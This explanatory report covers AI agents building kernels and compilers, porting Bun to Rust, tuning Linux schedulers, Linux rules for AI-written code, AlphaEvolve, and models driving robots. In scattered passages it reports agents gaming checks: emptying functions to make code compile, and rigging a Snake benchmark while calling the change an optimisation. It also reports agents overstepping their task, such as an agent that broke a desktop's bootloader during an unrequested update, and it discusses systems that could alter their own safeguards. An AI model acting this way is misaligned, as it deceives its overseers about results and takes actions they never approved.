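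vibix gives its agents the most freedom. A manager agent takes a broad topic, proposes a scope for the person to approve and divides the work. For new parts of the system, a research agent writes a design document and defends it against four simulated reviewers. Engineer agents then pick a task from the list, write the code, submit it for automated review, merge it and pick another. By 19 May the kernel could mount a disk and run separate programs in user mode, and the project had 56 open issues. In the terms used earlier, a person started the process, and the agents took the initiative over the next step. None of these accounts describes an agent installing its kernel on the computer it was itself running on.

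Columbia Technology Ventures, Columbia University's licensing office, makes the boldest claim and provides the least evidence. It advertises a method by which a developer and a language model produced a kernel that runs unmodified Linux programs about as fast as Linux does. The listing is an offer to license a patent-pending technology and includes no measurements.

### A compiler and a translated program

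Two larger projects show how far the models can go when the work is easier to check. In February 2026 the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, the program that turns C code into processor instructions. A kernel written in C, such as Linux, must be compiled before it can run. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the job took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, and produced 100,000 lines of Rust. The agents had no internet access. They divided the work by writing small files that marked tasks as taken, and a simple loop gave each agent a new session whenever it finished one. One agent stopped its own loop by running a command that killed every shell on its machine.

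The finished compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 for three families of processor, as well as the database SQLite, the video software FFmpeg and Doom, and it passed 99% of most compiler test suites. It still depended on GCC, the standard free compiler, in several places:

- GCC's assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, did that job in the demonstration. The agents' own versions were still faulty.
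- GCC compiled the 16-bit startup code for PCs. Linux allows 32 kilobytes for it, and the new compiler's version took up over 60.
- GCC also served as the reference during development. At first all 16 agents hit the same bug in the Linux build and overwrote one another's repairs. Carlini then had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler the rest. If the result failed, the fault lay in the second group, and the agents could narrow it down and work on different files.

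Even with every optimisation on, the compiler produced less efficient code than GCC did with none. Carlini tried hard to remove the remaining limits but largely failed, because new features kept breaking old ones. According to Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner concluded that AI automates implementation, which makes design and long-term care of the software more important. Progress between models was rapid. The previous version, Opus 4.5, could produce a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

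The second project was a translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and that many developers' tools depend on. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes moving its 535,496 lines from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May, with up to 64 copies of an early version of Fable 5 working at once. The work cost about $165,000 at list prices, and he thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so this too is a developer's account of its own model.

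Sumner first spent three hours with Claude working out how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and had the rules written down. Then, for each of the 1,448 files, one copy of the model wrote the translation, two others were shown only the changes and told to find faults in them, and a fourth applied the corrections. The first complete version did not compile, and fixing the dependencies between its parts revealed about 16,000 errors. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, some agents emptied the functions that caused errors, so he had to change their instructions. He read much of the code but relied mainly on Bun's tests, all of which passed on six platforms before he accepted the new version.

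Claude Code, the harness the agents used for this work, runs on Bun. It has used the Rust version since a release on 17 June, which made it start about 10% faster on Linux. Claude has therefore rewritten a layer of the software beneath its own harness, which is closer than any of the hobby kernels to the popular idea of an AI rewriting what it runs on. But Sumner chose the task and supervised it for 11 days, and people decided when to release the result.

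### Why an existing specification helps

Carlini's agents had to match a language standard, and Sumner's had to match an existing program. In each case, someone had already settled what the new software should do, down to small details, and had written tests to check it. Bun's tests are in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests work on both the Zig and Rust versions. They make nearly 1.4 million separate checks on one Linux system.

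With existing tests and the old program to check against, an agent can find out within minutes whether each change has made progress, without asking anyone. It can work on one failing test while other agents work on others. Where the documentation is vague, it can run the old program and look at the result. Because people wrote the tests before the new code existed, the tests are not based on the agent's misunderstandings. Carlini put most of his effort into tests for the same reason, and warned that an agent with a faulty checker will solve the wrong problem.

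The agent behind gistnoesis' *From Silicon to Screen*, a project from May 2026, wrote small programs that run directly on an emulated PC without an operating system. One benchmark required it to play Snake until the snake had eaten three pieces of food. The food appeared at random and the search took too long, so the agent changed the game to place each piece directly in front of the snake's head. The benchmark then passed in three steps, and the project's page describes the change as an optimisation.

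A new kernel has fewer of these advantages. It has to work on hardware whose manuals are incomplete, its worst bugs may not recur when someone tries to reproduce them, and a crash can destroy the record of what caused it. Imitating an existing system is easier because developers can compare the new system's behavior with the original's. The ntoskrnl-rs project did this kind of check with real Windows drivers and programs during the eight days after the 38 minutes.

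### Why starting up proves little

A successful start tests a kernel on only one sequence of events and one set of devices, and many of the worst faults depend on a different sequence. For example, two processors that need memory may both read the list of free blocks and take the same one, so that two programs write over each other's data. This happens only if the second processor reads the list just before the first marks the block as taken, so the kernel may run for months before it fails.

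The number of possible orders grows very fast. If two tasks run at the same time and each has *n* steps, the steps can interleave in (2*n*)!/(*n*!)² ways. For ten steps each, that makes 184,756 orders, and a test run tries one of them. Timing faults are also hard for AI to work with. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) found that agents could reproduce more than half of 100 known flaws in Linux, and that those involving timing were among the hardest.

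Rare hardware states cause similar trouble. A disk may report an error halfway through a write, or someone may pull out a USB stick while the kernel is reading from it. These events seldom happen with emulated devices unless a tester arranges them. Security is even harder to judge from a successful start, because a system can do everything its user asks and still allow things that nobody should be able to do. For example, VibeOS runs Doom well even though it has no memory protection.

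Suiche acknowledges that the tests on his kernel had another weakness. The model wrote both the kernel and the tests, so if it misunderstood how part of the processor works, both may contain the same mistake. When he published the second post, nobody had run the code through the standard tools for finding timing and memory faults. He concluded that AI can now write such a kernel faster than people can establish whether to trust it.

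### What testing, review and proof can establish

Ordinary tests check only the cases someone thought of. Bun's tests are unusually thorough, but they still missed 19 known faults that the translation introduced. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the instruction inside a developer check, while Rust removes the equivalent check, along with the instruction, from the version users receive. As a result, one feature worked on the developers' machines but failed for users. Another fault came from a temporary number that an agent had left in the code. It cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. Sumner's team has since fixed all 19 faults.

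Fuzzing tests cases that nobody thought of by generating huge numbers of odd inputs and watching for crashes. After the port, Bun's team ran its text-reading code this way 100 billion times and made about 15 repairs. To find timing faults, testers must also control the order of events. vibix includes a simulator that runs the scheduler in an order determined by a starting number, so anyone who finds a failing order can replay it exactly. It tries 10,000 random orders every night. Other tools can try every possible order for small pieces of code. These methods are good at finding faults, but a clean result doesn't rule out faults in cases they did not try.

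Review can catch problems that tests don't cover, such as a missing security check or a design that will be impossible to maintain. But it depends on the reader's time and knowledge, and the translation of Bun added about a million lines. Sumner reviewed the process, checking that the AI reviewers were catching real differences, and compared samples of the old and new code himself. One AI reviewer caught a serious fault, a translated function that released memory another part of the program was still using and would later release again. However, copies of the same model may miss the same faults.

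Formal proof gives the strongest assurance that code does what it should. A mathematical specification defines the intended behavior, and a proof, checked by a small, trusted program, shows that the code meets the specification for every possible input. In 2009 an Australian team completed such a proof for seL4, a kernel of roughly 9,000 lines. The proof took about 20 person-years, including the time spent building the necessary tools.

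AI may bring that cost down, since agents can now write proofs that a machine checks. *LARK* (2026) applies this to GPU kernels, which are short routines that do arithmetic on graphics chips and are unrelated to operating system kernels. Developers usually check AI-written GPU kernels by comparing their output with a reference on sample inputs. LARK instead fixes a theorem before anyone sees the code, and the proof checker Lean then examines the agents' proof of it. An agent's mistake about the code can therefore make the proof fail, but it cannot lead Lean to certify a different theorem.

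In LARK, an agent also translates the task description into mathematics. If that translation is wrong, the proof will establish the wrong property, so the researchers test the translation separately. A proof about an operating system has the same weakness, and it also assumes that the hardware behaves as its manual describes. GPU routines are an easier case than an operating system, because they have a clear mathematical purpose and don't have to support drivers, users or decades of old software.

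### AI-assisted code in Linux

Linux developers rely on testing, public review and a named person who answers for each change, rather than waiting for proof. They still require that named person when code is written with AI. Senior developers agreed at a 2025 meeting that human accountability was non-negotiable and that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The first written rules came out with Linux 7.0 in spring 2026.

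As of early November 2026, the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* lets contributors use AI to write code but forbids AI agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the contributor's right to submit the code. A person must add that line after reviewing all the AI-generated code, and takes full responsibility for the code. An assistant that looks for bugs must try to demonstrate any non-trivial bug with a working example, write a fix, test it and state what it could not check. It must never send anything to the developers itself. The rules depend on contributors' honesty, because nobody can reliably tell from a patch whether its author used AI.

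The rules on disclosure changed three times within a year:

1. The first version asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line that named the AI tool and the model.
2. In July Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, shortened the line to "Assisted-by: LLM", on the grounds that the model's name was free advertising and told developers little or nothing useful.
3. On 8 October the annual meeting of maintainers (the developers who decide which changes to accept) agreed to drop the line altogether, as Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) still called this a proposal on 16 October, but by early November the section had gone from the documentation.

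Linus Torvalds, who started Linux and still has the final say on it, opposes a ban on AI tools. He answered critics of the change by pointing to compilers, assemblers and text editors, which developers had never had to list under the disclosure rule.

While it lasted, the line gave a rough measure of AI's involvement in the kernel. In April, LWN (2026), a news site for Linux developers, found it on 105 of more than 12,000 changes waiting for the next release, or under 1%. By October it was on 1,884 of 18,533, about 10%, according to an LWN count that Linux Stans quotes. Part of the increase must come from contributors learning about a new rule, and some contributors may have used AI without reporting it. The line could also cover anything from a corrected comment to a whole driver, so the count measures reported use, not the share of the code that AI wrote.

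AI also reviews the changes. A program called Sashiko comments on patches on many of the kernel's mailing lists. According to a post on bubbles.town, the project claims that Sashiko finds 53.6% of a set of bugs that human reviewers missed and people later had to fix. That figure does not measure false alarms. Tabba (2026), in *Citation Needed*, the summary of a talk by a kernel developer at Google, confirms that Sashiko finds real bugs, but adds that in difficult parts of the kernel it also reports bugs that do not exist, for instance by confidently citing a nonexistent hardware feature. Tabba considers such a report worse than a missed bug because an expert has to spend time disproving it. To reduce false reports, some kernel developers run several models on each patch, according to Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026).

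None of these figures shows whether AI-assisted changes contain more faults than others. Researchers could have used the "Assisted-by" line to compare the two groups over several years, as bugs came to light. For changes submitted after the line was removed, they will need another way to tell which ones involved AI.

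## Changing the operating system beneath a running AI system

When a kernel fails in an emulator, its developer loses a few seconds. But to replace the operating system a computer is running, an agent needs permission to install the new version, the machine's startup checks must accept it, and someone or something must recover the machine if the new version fails. An agent with full rights on a single Linux computer can do this with ordinary tools. The most capable models, however, run in data centres that their agents' commands normally cannot reach. In the documented cases where AI has improved the software that AI systems depend on, it made much smaller changes, such as to a formula, a routine or a scheduling rule.

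### What it takes to replace a kernel

Installing a kernel on Linux mostly means copying files. The installer puts the new kernel and its drivers on the disk and adds an entry to the menu of the bootloader, the program that loads the kernel at startup. Only the administrator account, called root, may write to these places. The old kernel keeps running from memory until the next restart, when the new one takes over.

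What root rights allow depends on where the agent has them.

| Where the agent is root | What it can replace |
|---|---|
| In a container, a closed-off group of programs that shares the host computer's kernel | Programs and files inside the container, which has no kernel of its own |
| In a virtual machine, a computer imitated in software, with its own kernel | The virtual machine's kernel, but not the kernel of the host beneath it |
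| On the physical computer | The computer's own kernel, if the startup checks accept the new one |

These barriers depend on configuration, and a careless operator can give a container so many privileges that it barely separates the agent from the host.

On many PCs the startup check is Secure Boot, under which the firmware refuses any bootloader not signed with a trusted key. The bootloader then checks the kernel in a similar way. A kernel an agent has just compiled has no such signature. The owner can switch Secure Boot off or register a new key, but on a typical PC someone must confirm either change on the screen during startup, when no agent is running.

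Most versions of Linux keep the previous kernel in the bootloader's menu, so a person at the keyboard can go back to it. If nobody is nearby, an administrator can set the bootloader to try the new kernel once and return to the old one at the next start. If the new kernel freezes, a watchdog can restart the machine. This is a hardware timer that triggers a restart unless software keeps resetting it. Many phones keep two copies of the system and return to the old one if the new one repeatedly fails to start. These methods work best when a kernel fails early. If the new kernel starts normally and then damages files on the disk, going back to the old kernel does not repair them.

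Some changes need no restart. An administrator can load a new driver into a running kernel or adjust its settings. *Polymorph* (Sysman, Liargkovas et al., 2026) counts more than 140 settings that affect performance. Live patching redirects calls from a faulty kernel function to a corrected one. It suits small security fixes, but it cannot easily change how the kernel arranges data already in memory, so it is not a way to switch to a different kernel.

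### An agent that restarts its own computer

Suppose an inference program on a Linux desktop computer with a graphics card runs a small open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights). A harness on the same machine gives the model root access. The owner has switched off Secure Boot, and she asks the model to change the kernel's scheduler and allows it to restart the machine.

1. The agent downloads the kernel's source code, copies the current configuration, edits the scheduler and compiles the result. A mistake at this stage does no damage.
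2. It starts the new kernel in a virtual machine. This can reveal gross errors in the scheduler, but it does not test the drivers for the real disk and graphics card.
3. It installs the new kernel and sets the bootloader to try it once.
4. It saves notes on the disk about what it has done and what it should check next, and then gives the restart command.
5. The old kernel stops every program, including the harness and the inference program. The copy of the weights in memory disappears, along with any unfinished answer. The file that holds the weights stays on the disk.
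6. The firmware starts the bootloader, which loads the new kernel. The kernel finds the disk and starts the service manager, an ordinary program that launches everything on a list.
7. If the inference program and the harness are on that list, they start again. The inference program loads the weights, and the harness passes the saved notes to the model, which has no other record of the earlier session.

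The agent can use its root access to add both programs to the list, but it must do so before the restart. Between steps 5 and 7, no part of the AI system is running, so it cannot detect or repair a fault.

A missing driver can therefore keep the AI system from restarting. If the new kernel lacks the driver for the disk, it cannot read the files stored there and stops before the service manager starts. The weights are undamaged, but no program can load them. A watchdog may then reset the machine and bring back the old kernel, or the owner can select it from the boot menu.

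A mismatched graphics driver causes a less obvious failure. Graphics card makers often supply their drivers separately, and each driver must match the kernel. If it doesn't, the computer may start and let the owner log in, but the inference program finds no usable graphics card and quits. The watchdog does nothing because the kernel is running properly. Unless somebody has set up a separate check that the model is responding, the owner has to step in.

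A similar accident happened in 2024 to Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research. He asked an agent he had built around Claude to open a secure connection from his laptop to his desktop computer. Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence*, quoting The Register, reports that he expected the agent to find the desktop and stop. Instead it examined the system and began a software update, "which it then botched". According to Neowin, the agent installed a new Linux kernel and broke the bootloader, so the desktop no longer started. Shlegeris had noticed that the agent was going beyond its task and was amused enough to let it continue. The agent showed some initiative, but it used access that Shlegeris had granted and chose not to withdraw. The accident did not harm the AI system itself, because Claude's weights were on a company's servers, not on the desktop.

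### Models that run in a data centre

The company that hosts a frontier model keeps many copies of the weights. Each copy is usually spread over several chips, sometimes in more than one machine, and a program sends each request to a copy with spare capacity. An agent's commands normally run on a different computer from the model, so root access on that computer does not give the agent root access on the servers that run the model.

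Operators typically update the kernels on these servers in stages. They take a few machines out of service, let them finish their current requests, restart them with the new kernel and watch for errors before moving on to the next group. Other copies of the model answer users in the meantime, so a wrong driver disables a few machines but not the whole service. An agent could do this work only if it had access to the operator's deployment tools. The incidents that AI developers disclosed in 2026, in which agents reached systems outside their permitted scope, are relevant to whether an agent could get that access, but not to whether it could replace an operating system.

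A model can still influence the software it depends on if the operator's engineers ask it for better code and install the result themselves. Google has published the most detailed account of this.

### AlphaEvolve at Google

Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, AlphaEvolve repeatedly edits and tests code. Engineers supply a working program, mark the parts that Google's Gemini models may change, and write the automatic test that scores each version. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) describes four uses of the method on Google's computing systems.

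The first concerns Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines across Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while half its processor is idle, and no further job can use the idle part. AlphaEvolve started from the formula that Borg was already using to rank machines and found a better one. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and *m* the share of its free memory. The new formula is

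score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and Borg prefers the machine with the highest score. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The last two add up to 2 when the shares are equal and to more when they differ, so they penalise a poor fit. If a job would take half of both resources on one machine, that machine scores −3. A machine where it would take 20% of the processor capacity and 80% of the memory scores −5.25, although *c* and *m* have the same sum.

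Google tested the formula in a simulator that replayed past workloads, then on recent data that AlphaEvolve had not used, before deploying it on all its machines. Measurements after deployment showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. By May 2025 it had been in use for over a year, according to Google DeepMind (2025). The risk was small because the formula only ranks machines that Borg has already identified as able to run the job. Google preferred it to a neural network because engineers can read and debug a formula.

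The second use sped up Gemini's own training. A routine that multiplies large tables of numbers must cut them into tiles that fit the chip, and the best tile size varies with the table. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the size, using half of a collection of real table sizes, and Google tested the rule on the other half. The routine ran 23% faster on average than with the rule experts had designed. Gemini's total training time fell by 1%, which implies that the routine had accounted for roughly a twentieth of that time. AlphaEvolve could change only the tile sizes, not the multiplication itself, so a poor rule would have slowed the routine without making its answers wrong. Google uses the new rule in production. Gemini therefore helped speed up the training of Gemini models, but the weights of the model that proposed the rule did not change.

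AlphaEvolve also sped up code for serving a model to users. It edited compiler output for a central step of the network, making that step 32% faster and the code around it 15% faster. The system compared each version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. Novikov and colleagues present this as a demonstration that might lead to better compilers.

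In the fourth change, AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips. The chip's designers checked the change before Google included it in a forthcoming chip. Google's usual design software later found the same improvement independently, so AlphaEvolve's contribution was to find it earlier.

Google DeepMind's review *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that engineers now use the system regularly in chip design. The system also found a better rule for reorganising files in Spanner, Google's large database. Spanner writes more data to disk than its users send, partly because of this reorganising, and the new rule reduced the ratio of data written to data sent by 20%. AlphaEvolve took two days to find rules for managing a cache (a store of recently used data), work that had previously taken people months. The system has been generally available to Google Cloud customers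 since July 2026, according to Nawalgaria, a product manager at Google.

All these figures come from Google, which sells the product, and outsiders cannot repeat measurements made across its data centres. Still, they are the best evidence that AI can improve the software AI systems depend on in real use. None of the four changes replaced an operating system. In each case, people chose a small part of a large system and decided how to measure success.

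### Scheduling policies that the kernel checks

Researchers outside Google have had language models change part of the kernel itself without a restart. They use eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator add small programs to a running kernel. Before a program is loaded, a kernel component called the verifier rejects it if it might access forbidden memory or never finish. Since version 6.12, Linux has supported whole schedulers written this way. If one of them crashes or keeps a program waiting too long, the kernel removes it and returns to the default scheduler, so the computer and any model on it can keep running.

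The verifier checks whether a scheduler is safe for the kernel, but not whether it performs well. Sysman and colleagues tested a simple scheduler that passed the verifier and gave every task a 20-millisecond turn. It nearly doubled the output of one set of calculations. But when a database shared the processors with heavy background work, the time within which it answered 99% of requests rose from 18 milliseconds to 4.4 seconds.

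Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Agentic OS*, began by giving the agent Claude Code an empty folder and full permissions and asking it to write a basic scheduler. One attempt in three worked. That attempt took 33 minutes and cost $6, though an expert could typically do the job in five minutes, and on some workloads the scheduler it produced was slower than the default. The agent needed root access and could have crashed the machine during testing.

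Their own system, SchedCP, gives the agent no root rights. One agent examines what the computer is doing, a second plans a scheduler, a third writes or configures it, and a fourth records how well it worked. Each new scheduler has to pass several checks:

1. The kernel's verifier looks for unsafe code.
2. A separate program looks for faults that the verifier ignores, such as a rule that never gives some tasks a turn.
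3. The scheduler runs in a small virtual machine, where SchedCP tests its correctness and speed.
4. If it passes, SchedCP issues a signed token that permits a limited trial on the real machine, and it restores the old scheduler if performance drops.

No person approves the individual schedulers. Human control lies in the checks, which the researchers wrote in advance.

In SchedCP's best-known result, a computer compiled Linux 1.79 times as fast as with the default scheduler. The agent achieved this by choosing and configuring schedulers that people had already written. It also wrote new ones for eight batches of work, each with 39 short tasks and one long task. It worked out that the long task should start first so that it would not hold up the end of the batch, and this reduced the average delay by 20%. Each new scheduler took about two and a half minutes to generate and cost $0.45. Zheng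 and colleagues ran each case only three times and call the evaluation preliminary.

In *MorphSched*, one of several successors from 2026, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write a complete scheduler for each of 120 combinations of computer, main program and background load. Nobody edited the code, and the main program performed on average 26.5% better, on the measure chosen for it, than under the Linux default. A model told only to speed up one program may do so by starving the others of processor time, so the researchers also required the background work to keep a set share of its speed. Of 69 attempts across a selection of cases, 12 failed to compile or pass the verifier, 33 ran but missed their targets, and 24 succeeded. For the database Redis, the new schedulers beat five human-written ones under one kind of background load but lost to two of them under another.

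MorphSched tests each scheduler under the conditions for which the model wrote it, but real workloads change. Sysman and colleagues studied this problem with the page cache, where the kernel keeps recently used disk data in memory. They had AI systems write and refine rules for which data to discard, using short samples of recorded traffic. A system based on Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote rules with many fixed numbers that suited the sample. Claude Code with Opus 5, which received more information about the traffic, did slightly better. On data that none of the systems had seen, these rules improved on the Linux default by at most 3%.

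Polymorph uses the model only once, to write a rule with adjustable numbers. An ordinary program then tunes those numbers while the computer runs. Polymorph improved on the default by 8.4% on unseen data, compared with 4.2% for the best existing rule. For scheduling, it performed 2.75 times as well as the default on average across six workloads, compared with 2.27 times for the best fixed scheduler. Much of the gain therefore came from replacing the default scheduler, and a smaller part from continued tuning.

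The experiment in *AKTS* (Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh, 2026) is close to the example of an agent on a single computer. It ran a very small open-weight model on the machine whose scheduler the model was supposed to control. The model could only pick, by number, a policy that the kernel had already verified. In 16 of 48 decisions its answer was not a valid number (once it was "0.3"), but this did no harm because the kernel used its default rule instead. With a clearer prompt, this model and two larger ones gave valid answers, but each kept to one policy whether the computer was busy or quiet. In a performance test, AKTS switched policies according to the known load, not the model's choices. It served bursts of requests as quickly as a policy built for speed and completed 97% as much background work as a rival policy. Much larger models might choose better, but they would also use more of the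 computer's time.

### The SIGOPS proposal

These projects still depend on engineers to decide which part of a system the AI may improve and how to score the results. Five researchers from Microsoft and the University of Illinois proposed reducing this dependence in *The Next Horizon of System Intelligence*, a 2025 article for SIGOPS, the Association for Computing Machinery's operating-systems group. They call today's approach exogenous because people outside the system translate its problems into something a program can optimise. They want systems that "self-evolve from within". People would state general goals and the properties that must hold, and the system would monitor itself, identify problems, and write and install its own solutions.

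The proposal argues that AI models already have the main abilities this needs, since they know the principles of system design and can reason about faults, use measuring tools, write code, and learn from the results of a change. SchedCP combines most of these abilities on a small scale. Its agents work out what a workload needs before choosing a scheduler, but they work only on the scheduler and cannot alter the checks their code must pass.

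The researchers acknowledge that much is missing. They ask what would replace today's settings and interfaces if AI could change everything in a system, and how to define correctness and reliability for a system that keeps changing. They also leave open whether AI can design something as large as the Linux kernel or prove such a system safe.

Later work takes up parts of this plan. SIGOPS's *LDOS* proposes an operating system that allocates resources by learned rules, partly because public clouds use less than 10% of their capacity. SIGOPS's *The Long Game* describes a project that aims to give lasting memory to agents that repair running services. Current agents start each session from scratch, so if a fault returns, a new agent has to find the cause again. *An Agentic OS Kernel for Flexible and Enhanced Semantics* (Wang, 2026) proposes one possible new interface, in which a program describes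 what it wants and a language model assembles a plan from small kernel operations. The kernel stores checked plans for reuse so that later requests don't have to wait for the model.

For safety, Wang relies on every small operation applying the usual security checks, whatever plan the model produces. SchedCP and AKTS also keep their safeguards outside the AI's control. But a system that could change everything could also change its safeguards, and the SIGOPS proposal does not yet explain what would then keep it within its limits.

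## Connecting a language model to a robot or laboratory instrument

An agent that edits files can use the same few operating system requests for every disk. Robots and laboratory instruments have no such common interface. Most manufacturers provide their own commands, data formats and manuals, so engineers can spend weeks connecting one machine to the others in a laboratory. By late 2026, language models could do much of this work in minutes or hours. In the published cases, though, people had set up the equipment and told the model what to do with it.

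### What a connection requires

A program first has to find the device. An instrument on a USB cable usually identifies itself to the operating system by maker and model. A robot on a network has an address, which the program must know in advance or discover by broadcasting a message and seeing which machines answer. Some systems let the owner decide whether a machine answers. Strands Agents' *Robots working together* describes one of these, Strands Robots, an open-source library that Amazon supports. A robot using the library stays silent until its owner turns on sharing for that machine. It then announces itself and keeps signalling its presence, so an agent that joins later can see which robots are there and what they are doing.

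The program also needs an interface. A robot may accept commands through its maker's phone app, a programming library and ROS, which can differ in speed and in the sensors they make available. Some instruments have no programming interface at all, only buttons in a window on an attached PC. Choosing the wrong interface can waste hours, because online advice may be out of date or apply to a different model of the device.

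The program connecting a language model to a robot must translate both sensor data and commands. A camera sends compressed images, while a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, sends long lists of points. The program must decode this data and interpret it using the correct units and forward direction. A speed command of 1 may mean one metre per second on one robot and full speed on another, and many robots stop unless the program keeps repeating the command.

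The hardest things to learn are often limits that nobody has written down or that appear only in a paper manual. Mint's *Anthropic’s new AI system lets lab machines talk to each other* relays an example that Cristian Ponce, who heads the laboratory automation company Tetsuwan Scientific, gave to *Nature*. He said that to pipette, or transfer small amounts of liquid, a robot needs to know how thick the liquid is, how fast to draw it up and exactly where to hold the pipette. A technician learns these things by watching, but a model that receives only numbers and error codes has much less to learn from.

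### From a question to a moving robot

ROS makes several of these jobs easier. Programs in ROS exchange messages through named channels called topics, and any program can get a list of the topics and the message format of each. *ROS MCP Server*, an open-source project, gives language models access to this information through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for harnesses to give models tools from other programs. It relies on rosbridge, an add-on on the robot that converts ROS messages to and from text sent over a network.

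Suppose the owner of a small wheeled robot has started rosbridge on it and given the server the robot's network address. On her laptop, she asks the model, "What can this robot do?"

1. The harness sends her question to the model with descriptions of the server's tools. The model's output contains a request for the list of topics, and the server passes it to rosbridge.
2. A list of names comes back, such as `/camera/image_raw`, `/scan`, `/odom` and `/cmd_vel`. The robot has not moved.
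3. The model requests the message format of `/cmd_vel`. This is a standard ROS format called Twist, which has six numbers: the speeds along three axes, in metres per second, and the rates of turning about them, in radians per second.
4. The model answers that the robot has a camera and a laser scanner, keeps track of its own position, and can drive and turn. It infers this largely from the names, which a great many ROS programs share. For a topic with an unusual name, it would need a manual or an experiment.
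5. The owner replies, "Drive forward slowly for two seconds." The model requests a message on `/cmd_vel` with a forward speed of 0.2 metres per second. The harness may ask her to approve it.
6. The server sends rosbridge a line of text such as `{"op": "publish", "topic": "/cmd_vel", "msg": {"linear": {"x": 0.2}}}`. Rosbridge sets the other five numbers to zero and publishes an ordinary ROS message.
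7. The robot's movement controller listens to that topic and converts the speed into commands for the wheels. Many controllers stop the robot if no new message arrives within a fraction of a second, so the server may have to repeat the message for two seconds and then send a speed of zero.
8. The model requests a reading from `/odom`, the robot's estimate of its own position, and checks that it has moved about 0.4 metres.

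The last step is necessary because ROS gives no error when a message goes to a topic that no program subscribes to. The command would appear to succeed, but the robot would not move.

The project advertises that the robot's source code needs no changes, but the robot must already run ROS and have a movement controller that accepts velocity messages. Someone must also install rosbridge and put the robot on a network that the laptop can reach. If the robot's software is closed, someone must first write a ROS driver for it.

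In one of the project's demonstrations, Google's Gemini model is told to take a Coke from the fridge and go to the living room. Gemini chooses the steps, and two existing ROS packages, Nav2 and MoveIt, plan the robot's route and arm movements. In another, Claude tests the gripper of a production industrial robot with only the technicians' manuals for reference, finds an anomaly and reports its cause. A third uses a simulated robot dog. The project chose these videos and gives no count of failed attempts.

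The server can pass on a dangerous speed as easily as a safe one, and its developers list permissions as a feature they would like contributors to add. proxi666's *Amazing ROS 2 MCP*, a similar program that works without rosbridge, has basic protection. It can cap the speed, block chosen topics, or do a dry run, in which commands do not reach the robot.

### Project Fetch in August 2025

Anthropic's robot-dog experiment, Project Fetch, is the most detailed public test of how well a language model handles an unfamiliar robot. It used Unitree Go2 quadrupeds, which are commercially available and can already walk and balance. Before the experiment, Anthropic tested whether its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, could do the tasks alone. It could not, because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

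The two teams of four then had one day for eight tasks in three phases. They began by steering the robot to the ball with the manufacturer's handheld controller. Next they had to connect a laptop, read the camera and lidar, and write their own steering program. Finally, the robot had to find the ball and bring it back without a person steering.

The team with Claude completed seven tasks and the other team completed six. Anthropic found the clearest difference in connecting to the robot. There are several ways to connect, and some of the online information about them is wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim and gave up on the easiest method. It still had not connected by lunch, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint. Once the camera worked, the team moved on to the final phase, except for one member who kept working on the lidar and succeeded only near the end of the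 day.

Claude was less help once the robot was connected. The team without Claude wrote a steering program faster, although its program showed the driver only occasional still images, while the other team's showed live video. The team without Claude was also quicker at tracking the robot's position. Claude's team had nearly solved that problem in about the same time, but its map had the coordinates flipped. The team tried a different method, which failed, before returning to fix the original. Claude's team wrote about nine times as much code as the other team, some of it for side projects.

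Claude's team also made mistakes that had little to do with programming. It set its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anything. A speed cap would not have caught this error, since one metre per second is a gentle walking pace. The team also trained its program to recognise a green ball, but the robot had trouble with the ball when it lay on green artificial grass.

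### Project Fetch in June 2026

Ten months later, Anthropic repeated the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to the next task. The model ran in the Claude Code harness and went through the tasks three times.

| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
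|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| Five tasks, up to detecting the ball | Not all completed | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |
| Fetching the ball without a person steering | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The model quickly found the best way to reach the sensors, and much of its code worked the first time. It chose an outdated method for detecting objects, which probably made one trial much slower at that step, but it worked around the problem.

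Claude could walk the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but had too little control to get it there. A person with the handheld controller sees the ball roll off course, works out which push caused it and makes the next push smaller. Anthropic's participants learned to do this with practice, and one of its researchers who had more robotics experience managed to program it. Anthropic thinks Claude could probably do the same with more time and a better harness, but its trials did not test that.

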